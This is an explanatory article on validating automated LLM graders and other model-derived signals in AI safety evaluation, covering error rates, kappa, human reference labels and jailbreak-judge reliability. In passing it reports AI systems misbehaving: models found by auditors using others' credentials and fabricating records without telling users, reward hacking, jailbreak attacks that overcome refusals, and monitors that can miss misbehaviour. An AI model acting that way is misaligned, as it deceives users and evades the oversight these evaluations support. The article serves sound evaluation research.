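# How much weight to give automated graders and other model-derived signals in AI safety evaluation

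## What automated graders and other model-derived signals are

An automated grader is an AI model that assigns a label or score to another model's output. Research papers also call it an autograder or an "LLM judge", after the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers and outside testers rely on graders in safety evaluations. Anthropic's recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), define a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities.

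In a hypothetical example of automated grading, a tester sends the model under test a prompt in which someone with a bad toothache asks how many paracetamol tablets they can take in a day. The model gives a number above the maximum on the packet and advises seeing a dentist. The tester passes the prompt and response to a second model, the grader, along with a rubric, which is a written rule for choosing the label. The rubric might be "harmful if the response gives a dose above the licensed maximum, whatever warnings come with it". The grader labels the response "harmful", perhaps with a sentence of explanation. The tester does the same for 2,000 prompts, the grader flags 160 responses, and the tester reports a harmful-response rate of 8%.

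That rubric's wording about warnings guards against a known mistake. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper that covered Anthropic's recommendations, a warning can lead a grader to pass a response that still gives the harmful information. Some testers address this by asking several narrow questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked each grader six yes/no questions, including whether the response was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it carried warnings. The toothache answer would get a "yes" for warnings and should get a "no" for safety, so the reported rate depends on which question the tester uses to calculate it.

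### Why evaluators use automated graders

Evaluators use automated graders mainly because there is too much output for people to assess. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, used graders to check its products' output for faults 2.5 million times over six months. At one minute per item, the same work would take people roughly 42,000 hours, or about 45 people reading full time for those six months. Much smaller tests can also be too large for people to label. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple test with one prompt and one response. With five attempts per item and six questions per response, 1,000 items would require 30,000 judgements for a single model.

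Producing each label can also take very little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations right after it responds. Because the system has already processed the conversation, the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output.

Consistency is a more limited advantage. A grader applies the same rubric text to the last item as to the first, without fatigue, and a tester who changes the rubric can regrade old responses in an afternoon. But Vishnubhotla's group found that the same grader often changed its verdict when they translated or paraphrased the response. Using graders also spares people from reading some of the descriptions of abuse, violence and self-harm in safety test sets.

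Developers now base major decisions partly on these labels. Anthropic says safety evaluations help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using Anthropic's own models to grade Claude's responses, with human review as an additional check. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind runs automated safety evaluations alongside manual attacks by specialist teams, and that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review. Anthropic also tells developers to validate AI graders against human judgement. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists this among Anthropic's three priorities.

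### Other signals that come from models

A model-derived signal is any evidence that a model produces or infers, such as a grader's label. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading safety evaluations the way biologists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In her example, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and claim that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. Faster breakdown of the protein could give the same result. The same two questions apply to each kind of model-derived signal.

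| Signal | What the evaluator observes | What the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted grader's label | A verdict from a model that received a rubric and a response | The response is harmful in the rubric's sense |
| Trained classifier's score | A number above or below a threshold | The text belongs to the category that the classifier learned from examples |
| Monitor's flag | An alert on a stretch of training or live use | The model misbehaved there, and behaved where no alert appeared |
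| Probe's score | A pattern in the model's internal activations | The model represents something such as deception or awareness of a test |
| Automated auditor's report | Transcripts of behaviour that the auditor provoked, with a summary | The model has a tendency that would appear elsewhere |
| Model's rating of its developer's work | A written opinion | The work is sound |

Developers build a definition of harm into a trained classifier such as Llama Guard through its training examples, whereas a prompted grader uses a written rubric that anyone can change. The choice of instrument affects the result. On one set of questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labelled 64% safe, while six prompted graders labelled between 13% and 81% safe. Part of that spread arises because only the prompted graders had a third option, "dual-use".

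Monitors check a model's behaviour during training or use, rather than on a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. OpenAI also monitors its staff's use of its models. It acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changes in tasks and users complicate comparisons between models. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, a different workload or failures that the monitor cannot detect.

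The self-assessment method is also a monitor. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a stronger prompted classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the reference is another model, the 78% measures agreement between two models and does not account for misuse that both miss.

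Probes are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, describes experiments with other tools that use activations, including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features. All of these tools require a long inference from evidence to conclusion, because the evaluator observes numbers and a researcher or another model supplies the label "deception".

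OpenAI gives automated auditor agents considerable computing power to alter tasks, watch how a model responds and adapt the next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A person can check the transcript to confirm that this happened, so the observation is unusually reliable. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because the auditor was looking for failures.

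Models also review the safety work of the companies that made them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations lists "Circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades itself or related models, as a common problem. Models' ability to judge safety research is also limited so far. Business Standard cites an Anthropic benchmark of research proposals on which the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. A specific objection from a model's review is still useful because a person can follow it up, while general approval gives them much less to check.

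### Four rates from one table

Suppose experts read all 2,000 responses from the toothache test and label them correctly. Each response then falls into one of four cells. The numbers below are invented, but they match the 160 flags the tester reported.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the grader | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Left unflagged | 16 | 1,824 | 1,840 |
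| Total | 80 | 1,920 | 2,000 |

A "positive" is a flagged response, so the 96 are false positives (false alarms) and the 16 are false negatives (misses). Four rates follow:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags: 64/80, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it leaves unflagged: 1,824/1,920, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 5%.
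- Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful: 64/160, or 40%.
- The base rate is the true share of harmful responses: 80/2,000, or 4%.

The tester reported 8%, twice the base rate, and could not have detected the overestimate from accuracy alone. The grader is right on 1,888 of 2,000 responses, or 94.4%, but a useless grader that flagged nothing would score 96%.

Without the experts, the tester has only the right-hand column, which fits many different tables. For example, if 200 responses were truly harmful, and the grader caught 140 of them and wrongly flagged 20 others, the total flagged would still be 160. The true rate would then be 10%, higher than the reported 8%.

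### Random and systematic error

Random error raises some results and lowers others, averaging zero. The tester's random draw of 2,000 prompts introduces this kind of error. For a reported rate p from n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6.8% to 9.2%. With 200,000 responses, the interval narrows to between 7.9% and 8.1%.

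Both intervals miss the true 4%. The excess of false alarms over misses is a systematic error, meaning it shifts the estimate in the same direction each time, so grading more responses only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, recommends many questions with a slightly weaker automated signal over a few better-graded ones. That is a good trade only when the weakness is random, not systematic.

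Random error and bias are easy to confuse because mistakes that fall on individual responses at random can still bias a rate. Suppose 80 of 2,000 responses are harmful, a rate of 4%, and a grader mislabels a random 5% of all responses. It misses 4 of the 80 harmful responses and wrongly flags 96 of the 1,920 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 8.6%. The mistakes don't cancel because there are far more harmless responses to mislabel.

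Many known faults of graders bias scores in a particular direction. According to Google guidance summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), graders favour longer answers, give undue weight to grammar or formatting, and score responses from related models more highly. After a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. An investigation traced the drop to the measurement, which grading more responses would not have revealed.

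MagicSchool's later remedy was to run the same grader up to five times on a response and record a failure only if every run agreed. This removes verdicts that vary from run to run, but not mistakes the grader makes every time it sees a certain kind of response.

### Why safety evaluation is a hard case

Harmful outputs are usually rare, which lowers a grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A grader might catch every harmful response and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a million responses would still yield 1,000 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, a precision of about 9%. Rohlfs and colleagues found an extreme case on a synthetic benchmark, where 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were correct before they recalibrated their graders and 43 of 88 (49%) were correct afterwards.

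Low published rates have the same weakness. iAfrica's report on an AI hazard tracker from the testing company Gray Swan lists rates of reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) from 0.8% for the best model to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The report does not describe the grading. If an automated grader produced the figures, a false-positive rate of 0.8% could account for the best model's entire rate even if that model never cheated, but would barely affect the worst model's rate.

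OpenAI notes that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic or may need conditions that its existing tests do not cover, so evaluators have few real examples on which to check a grader. Less overt harm is also difficult to grade. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found graders more consistent on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. In those fields, one grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. Those ratings may or may not be errors, depending on what the tester meant by "safe".

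How much harm each kind of mistake does also depends on how the grader is used. At MagicSchool, flags go to a small group of analysts, while separate safeguards handle live conversations. False alarms waste the analysts' limited attention, so the team rewrote its rubrics to let borderline cases pass. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a miss is worse, because a dangerous behaviour could reach the public unnoticed. False alarms still do harm there, because they count against a model for answering properly. If the developer trains the model to avoid them, it may end up refusing reasonable requests, which Anthropic treats as a failure in its own right.

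## Building a human reference and measuring agreement with it

To find out which of the 160 flags in the toothache example were right, the tester needs people to label some of the responses the grader labelled. Each human judgement is a reference label, and the responses with both a reference label and a grader label make up the validation sample. The tester bases any later claim about the grader's errors on this sample, so faults in the human labels carry over into the claim.

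### Defining harm and choosing who judges it

Building a human reference starts with a definition, which has to settle the cases on which sensible people would disagree. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give advice after reading contradictory documents, for instance on high doses of vitamin D. Human annotators were told to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the response recommended or normalised the dangerous course. The automated graders were given no such rule and were asked only how dangerous, harmful or unsafe the response was. Their main error was marking cautious discussion of risk as dangerous. Part of that is probably poor grading, but part may be due to the difference in instructions, which can be ruled out by giving annotators and graders the same definition.

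Giving a grader a written definition does not guarantee that the grader will follow it. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, cites an experiment by Alloula and colleagues in which graders received altered definitions of safety. The graders changed 5% of their verdicts on average, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%.

Reynolds also found an example that supports asking separate, narrow questions, as Vishnubhotla's group did. In one test, a model refused to reveal a secret code word but repeated it while explaining the refusal. That response passes if the question is whether the model refused, but fails if the question is whether it kept the word secret.

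Evaluators should fix the expected answers before anyone reads the outputs. In another of Reynolds's items, models had to follow "the previous instruction" when two earlier instructions could fit. He expected them to point out the ambiguity, but all three named a colour, and they didn't all name the same one. Reynolds began to suspect that his reference label was wrong. He left it unchanged, because revising it then would have let the outputs influence the standard for judging them, and he set the item aside for adjudicators who would not see the outputs.

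Raters need enough expertise to apply the definition. A pharmacist can say whether a paracetamol dose exceeds the licensed maximum, but most people would have to look it up. Yu's two annotators had graduate-level experience of language-processing research, and neither was an author. That background probably equips someone to see whether a response recommends an action, but it is less help in deciding whether 10,000 units of vitamin D a day is dangerous. Reynolds wrote the test items and was the only rater, and he calls the resulting labels provisional.

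### Labelling independently and handling disagreement

Raters should label alone, in random order, without seeing the grader's verdict. Otherwise agreement partly measures how far one judge has copied another.

Testers should also keep the reference out of the grader's prompt. Reynolds ran three graders twice on the same 54 responses, once with each item's expected behaviour in the prompt and once without it. The strongest grader caught six of seven policy violations with the expected behaviour in the prompt and three without it. With so few items, the effect is uncertain. Pooled across the three graders, removing the expected behaviour lowered agreement on policy compliance by 5.2 percentage points, with an interval from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 21.6. Testers should still treat any validation run with the expected behaviour in the prompt as a best case.

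When two raters disagree, someone has to work out why before choosing between their labels. Reynolds sorts the causes into four groups: a slip or a misread code, missing context, a badly written item, and a real conflict between criteria. Correcting the label fixes a slip, and supplying the missing context may fix a misunderstanding. Discussion won't resolve a conflict between criteria, and Reynolds would keep the item and mark it as ambiguous.

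When criteria allow more than one reasonable reading, a rater may consider several labels correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. The usual procedure forces each rater to choose one label and then treats the majority choice as the truth. Their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), shows that this can favour the wrong grader.

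Suppose a response gives the correct adult maximum for paracetamol but never asks whether the person also takes a cold remedy that contains it. The rubric says "harmful if the response could lead to an overdose". Of 100 pharmacists, 30 would accept only "harmful", 30 only "harmless", and 40 either label. If a quarter of those 40 choose "harmful" when forced to pick one, "harmless" wins 60 to 40 and becomes the reference label. If three quarters do, the label becomes "harmful" by the same margin, although no pharmacist has changed their mind about the response. In either case, a grader that resolves the ambiguity the other way is marked wrong for a verdict that 70 of the 100 pharmacists would accept.

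Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the same work, write this as O = F(Eθ). Here θ is the distribution of the sets of labels that raters would endorse on a careful reading, E adds lapses of attention, F turns each set into one forced choice, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In the pharmacist example there are no lapses, and F contains the quarter or three quarters. Only O is observed, and many combinations of θ and F produce the same O. The model makes the simplifying assumption that lapses and tie-breaking habits are the same for all raters.

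The remedy is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, Guerdan's group found that validation on forced choices could, at worst, select a grader 30% worse than the one chosen using these fuller answers. The tester must then make a policy choice about what share of raters has to accept "harmful" before a response counts as harmful. A team screening for rare, severe harm might set the share low. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed graders refusing to call any financial advice safe, and fuller answers would at least show whether experts find that position defensible.

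### How many raters, and which responses

Labelling budgets are limited, so using more raters per response means labelling fewer responses. *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide the budget so that repeating the evaluation would give the same result. The usual three to five raters per item are not enough, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. The researchers recommend at least ten. About 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the budget is divided well between items and raters, but a poor division gives unreliable results even with a larger budget.

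The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on what the tester wants to measure. Using many items with fewer raters on each works better if only the majority label matters, but measuring how opinion divides takes more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents this as a trade-off to optimise for each evaluation, so ten raters per item is not a universal minimum.

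For rare harms, I expect the main constraint to be a shortage of harmful items, which the advice on repeatability doesn't address. With 1,000 labels at ten per response, the toothache tester could cover 100 responses. At a base rate of 4%, only about four of them would be harmful, which is too few to estimate a grader's sensitivity. Even a random sample of 200 would contain only about eight, and if the grader caught six of those, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 41% to 93%.

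A better plan is to sample flagged and unflagged responses at different rates and record those rates. The tester could have experts label all 160 flagged responses and a random 240 of the 1,840 unflagged ones. In the full table from the toothache example, the flagged group contains 64 harmful responses, and the 240 would contain about two. Each of those two represents about 7.7 unflagged responses (1,840/240), so the estimated number of misses is 15 and the estimated sensitivity is 81%. Finding one harmful response among the 240 would have given 89%, and finding four would have given 68%. This plan measures false alarms well, but the estimate of misses is still imprecise because nobody knows which unflagged responses are likely to be harmful. The tester can use a second, different grader to identify suspicious ones, as long as the tester samples those at a known rate too.

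### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest comparison is the share of responses on which grader and people agree, but on that measure a grader that flagged nothing outscored the toothache tester's. Cohen's kappa removes that advantage:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both judges kept their overall rates of "harmful" and "harmless" but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

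In the toothache table, pₒ is 0.944. The grader flags 8% and the experts 4%, so pₑ is 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96, or 0.886. Kappa is (0.944 − 0.886)/(1 − 0.886), about 0.51. The grader that flags nothing has a kappa of 0.

Reynolds's pilot shows how much raw agreement can overstate a real grader's performance. Three models produced 54 responses to 18 items. For each kind of label, Reynolds reports how often the grader exactly matched his own label, alongside the score of a constant judge that always gives the most common answer. On safety risk, the grader agreed with him on 72.2% of responses, while the constant judge would have scored 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14. Reynolds gave 11 responses a risk label, and the grader matched none of those labels.

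Although the grader matched none of Reynolds's labels in the 11 cases, it may have noticed some risk in about half of them and misclassified it. If there had been only two labels, zero matches would put kappa at about −0.12, below chance. The published value of 0.14 is possible only if there were several risk labels, and it implies that the grader gave roughly five of the 11 cases a label that was neither the most common one nor Reynolds's. Anyone deciding whether to use such a grader for screening would want to know how many of these cases it gave any risk label, as well as how many it matched exactly.

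The sample is also tiny, with 54 responses to 18 items. The three responses to each item tend to succeed or fail together, so Reynolds computed his intervals by resampling items rather than responses. For safety risk, the interval for kappa ran from −0.09 to 0.33. The pilot results are consistent with a grader that performs at chance, so they give no reason to trust this one.

In another part of the pilot, a grader improved its score by ignoring a category. Reynolds labelled task success as full, partial or failed. The best grader agreed with his labels 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a judge that always gives the same label. That grader never used "partial", so it missed all 11 partial successes, and its lead came from the easier labels.

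Kappa, however, depends on the base rate. Validating the toothache grader, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, on a sample where half the responses are harmful lowers agreement to 87.5% and chance agreement to 50%, but raises kappa from 0.51 to 0.75, even though the grader is no better. Kappas from samples with different mixes of harmful and harmless responses are therefore not comparable, and the customary verbal grades, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, don't adjust for the mix. Kappa also treats a miss and a false alarm alike. It's fine as a headline figure, but the four counts should always accompany it.

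### One validation table in full

Said and Sani (2025) published enough detail in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* to rebuild those counts. They sent harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to three models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses, and two experts then labelled 270 of them. The grader matched the human label on 234, missed 26 harmful responses, and wrongly flagged 10 responses as harmful.

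The reported precision of 94.4%, with 10 false alarms, is consistent with 167 to 170 correct flags. The table uses 167. The other values would change the error rates below by about half a percentage point.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader: harmful | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Grader: harmless | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

In Said and Sani's data, the grader missed 26 of 193 harmful responses (13.5%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 77 harmless ones (13.0%), so it is about equally prone to both mistakes. The 95% intervals are roughly 9% to 19% for misses and 7% to 22% for false alarms, and even these are too narrow because the responses come from only 60 underlying requests. Said and Sani report a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, and conclude that the grader misses one violation in ten and is rarely too strict. Their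 rates are lower because they divide both counts by all 270 responses, instead of dividing misses by the number of harmful responses and false alarms by the number of harmless ones, as is usual.

The choice of denominator matters as soon as someone applies the result elsewhere. In this sample the people called 71% of responses harmful and the grader 66%, so Said and Sani reasonably treat their overall figure of 64.8% as an underestimate. The grader undercounts here because harmful responses are the majority and offer more chances to miss. If the same error rates held for the 2,000 toothache responses, the grader would catch about 69 of the 80 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 249 of the 1,920 harmless ones. It would report 16% where the truth is 4%. A reader who took 3.7% as the false-positive rate would expect only 71 false alarms. (Whether error rates do hold on new material needs its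 own test.)

Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 and describe it as agreement between the two experts. But the table above also gives a kappa of 0.692 between the grader and the human labels, and none of the other possible counts does. This could be a coincidence, but more likely the published figure compares the grader with the human labels, in which case the agreement between the experts is unknown. If the experts' kappa really was 0.692, then with this mix of labels they would have disagreed on about 34 of the 270 responses, almost as many as the 36 on which the grader differed from the human label. Some of the grader's "errors" could then be responses that the experts disputed.

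The grader's verdicts differed from the human labels on 13% of the sample, and its own confidence, which averaged 0.99, did not reflect this.

One pooled table can also hide differences between the systems under test. Said and Sani had a second grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, mark 150 responses. Both graders rated Claude safe 40% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 3 Pro, a related model, safe 26% of the time, while GPT-4o rated it safe 18% of the time. If the 150 responses were divided evenly among the three models, that gap is four responses. This is consistent with graders favouring related models, but the gap is far too small to confirm it. Splitting the human-labelled sample by model would be the natural check.

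### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Testers sometimes run a grader several times and take stable verdicts as a sign of quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested this assumption on 21 graders from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements across three public benchmarks. In most of the tasks, graders chose the better of two responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm labels.

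One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It also had the worst position bias. When the researchers showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured one position 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased grader would have favoured each half the time. Its kappa on the benchmark with objectively correct answers was 0.289, the third lowest. The model was repeating the same mistake, which test-retest reliability doesn't detect. A harm grader has no first and second position to prefer, but it would look just as dependable if it always rated responses harmless when they contained a warning.

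Rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and twentieth on the one with correct answers. A grader's published rank on another task is therefore a weak reason to choose it for judging harm.

Norman's group also report that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on the preference benchmark, and they attribute the gap to chance. I don't think chance explains most of it. They estimate chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of 0.78 for 85% agreement, but they found about 0.48. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures cover different items. The recommendation to lead with kappa still holds, but a tester should compute both on the same responses.

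Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how a poor grader affects a study's conclusions. They compared three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) against human labels on 194 responses.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Rated dangerous | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.12 | 41% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.38 | 32% | 24% |
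| People | – | 15% | – |

The two smaller graders were unreliable even for comparing models and prompts, where overestimating danger might not have mattered. Their ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. By the 3B grader's labels, telling Mistral-7B to reconcile contradictions before answering raised its rate of dangerous advice from 18% to 57%, but by human labels the rate was 6% without the instruction and 5% with it. Both sets of labels did show that giving Qwen2.5-7B permission to express uncertainty reduced the rate, from 67% to 35% by the grader's labels and from 15% to 8% by human labels.

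The automated scores could not distinguish the real effect from the false one, and the false one was larger. Yu's group therefore call their paper a qualitative diagnosis rather than a precise measurement, which seems right. Their human reference is also limited, because only 45 of the 194 responses had a second annotator and most of the labels rest on one person's judgement. On those 45, the two annotators agreed about safe versus dangerous 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73.

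### The alternative annotator test

A kappa of 0.5 or 0.7 is not enough to tell whether a grader is good enough to stand in for a person. The natural comparison is with how well people agree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a statistical procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three people to have labelled the same items.

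The tester sets one person aside, say the first of three pharmacists, and checks for each response whether the grader or that pharmacist comes closer to the labels of the other two. A tie counts for both. The tester then calculates the share of responses on which each does at least as well as the other. The grader beats the pharmacist if its share is significantly higher than the pharmacist's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the higher cost of people, and suggested values range from 0.1 for crowd workers to 0.2 for experts. The tester repeats the comparison for each person, adjusts for running several tests, and accepts the grader if it beats at least half of the people.

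Suppose that on 100 responses the grader comes strictly closer 8 times, the pharmacist 12 times, and they tie on 80. The grader is then at least as close as the pharmacist on 88% of responses, and the pharmacist is at least as close as the grader on 92%, a difference of −0.04 with a standard error of about 0.045. If ε is 0.2, the difference is 3.6 standard errors above −ε. If ε is 0.1, it is only 1.3 above, which is not significant. The same labels can therefore justify replacing a pharmacist or not, depending on ε, so the tester should choose ε before looking at the results.

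A more serious problem arises when harmful responses are rare. Suppose four of the 100 responses are harmful, and the pharmacist judges those correctly but gets two harmless ones wrong. A grader that flags nothing loses to the pharmacist on four responses, wins on two and ties on 94. The difference is −0.02, so this useless grader easily passes at either allowance. The test usually treats all responses alike, so for safety work it makes sense to run it on a sample with many harmful responses, or on the harmful and harmless ones separately.

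### What agreement with fallible people can establish

Passing such a test shows that the grader could replace one of these raters on this kind of material without changing the labels much, but not that the labels are correct.

Human error can make a good grader look bad. Suppose a perfect grader and human raters both judge the 2,000 toothache responses, 80 of which are harmful. The raters catch 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless ones, so they flag 72 harmful responses and 58 harmless ones, 130 in all. The perfect grader flags only the 80 harmful ones. Measured against the raters, the grader appears to have a sensitivity of 72/130, or 55%, and its kappa is 0.67, close to the values reported by Said and Sani and by Yu's group. A kappa of that size could therefore come from a poor grader and careful raters, or from a good grader and raters who make mistakes.

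Mistakes that the raters and the grader share inflate agreement. If a line about seeing a dentist leads both to pass responses containing overdoses, agreement will be excellent even though both are wrong. Adding more raters of the same kind only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Raters with a different background may catch the mistake, as may rechecking a sample of the responses that everyone passed.

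Some rubrics can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. The dose limit in the toothache rubric, for instance, is printed on the packet. A tester can write 50 responses with doses just above and just below that limit, give them to both the grader and the pharmacists, and count the mistakes each makes. Written examples are cleaner than real ones, so both will probably make fewer mistakes than they would on real responses, but the test still shows who is wrong when they disagree. A rubric about whether a response encourages self-harm or gives unsuitable financial advice has no such limit to check against, so the best available reference is the careful judgement of qualified people, with their disagreements recorded.

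## Testing a grader under the conditions in which it will be used

The developers of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, also released a classifier trained to grade whether a response does what the request asked. Several groups have since compared the classifier with human labels, each on different responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 responses that the developers had collected to validate the classifier, and the classifier missed 2.6% of the harmful ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 100 responses from another benchmark, where it missed 12% of the harmful ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,040 responses from two of Meta's Llama models, and the classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones, or 44%.

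The three groups defined harm somewhat differently, and with only 48 harmful responses, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 31% to 58%. Even so, a tester who chose the classifier because of its first result would have expected it to miss one harmful response in 40, but it would have missed nearly half of the harmful Llama responses.

### What changes between validation and use

Distribution shift is a difference between the responses used to validate a grader and the responses it later grades. A change in the model under test can cause it. Some models refuse in one sentence, while others explain at length what they won't help with, and a grader validated on short refusals may mistake the explanation for harmful content.

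Style can shift even when the model stays the same. A request for a story or a bulleted list changes the form of the response, and prompts designed to get past a model's refusals can produce garbled text unlike anything in an ordinary validation sample.

The kind of harm matters because some graders have no category for certain kinds. OpenAI's Moderation tool, one of eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues compared, doesn't cover misinformation. It missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses, and 23 of those 35 answered requests for misinformation.

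A grader can also do well on a validation sample by relying on a feature that merely correlates with safety in that sample. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, give the example of a sample in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. If none of the harmful responses do, a grader that flags every response without an apology has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. The same grader would flag every response from a model that never apologises, so its specificity would be zero.

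### Near-chance accuracy on hard cases

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested graders under all of these shifts at once. They sent 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B), each both plainly and with four kinds of attack meant to overcome refusals. The StrongREJECT grader screened the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of the outputs it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-item quiz did the other 4,272. A check of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful. Labels ran from 1 to 5, and an output labelled 3 ("partial compliance") or higher counted as harmful, even if its instructions would not have worked.

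The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack. The paper gives two figures for average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also varied between pairings. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on outputs from Gemma 27B.

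Changing the score at which the grader flags a response wouldn't have helped much. A grader's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Agreement among the graders did not reliably indicate that they were right. Schwinn and colleagues scored agreement as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of graders that flag a response and H is the entropy in bits. Four matching verdicts score 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. Average agreement was close to 1 on several kinds of request where the graders consistently contradicted the human labels. One grader's accuracy fell to 17%, far below chance, on outputs that all the other graders got wrong. The graders were therefore making the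 same mistakes, which limits how much a panel can improve on a single grader.

The paper's summary, that graders perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip", describes their performance on hard cases. People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals, which make up most of the output and are easy to grade. This screening also removed much of the variation that graders use to tell harmful responses from harmless ones, because whatever made StrongREJECT flag a harmless response may well make a similar grader flag it too.

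The rebalancing also affects the accuracy figure. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a grader that flagged everything or nothing would score 50%. An accuracy of 57% could come from a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 19%, or the other way round, and those two graders would bias the reported rate in opposite directions.

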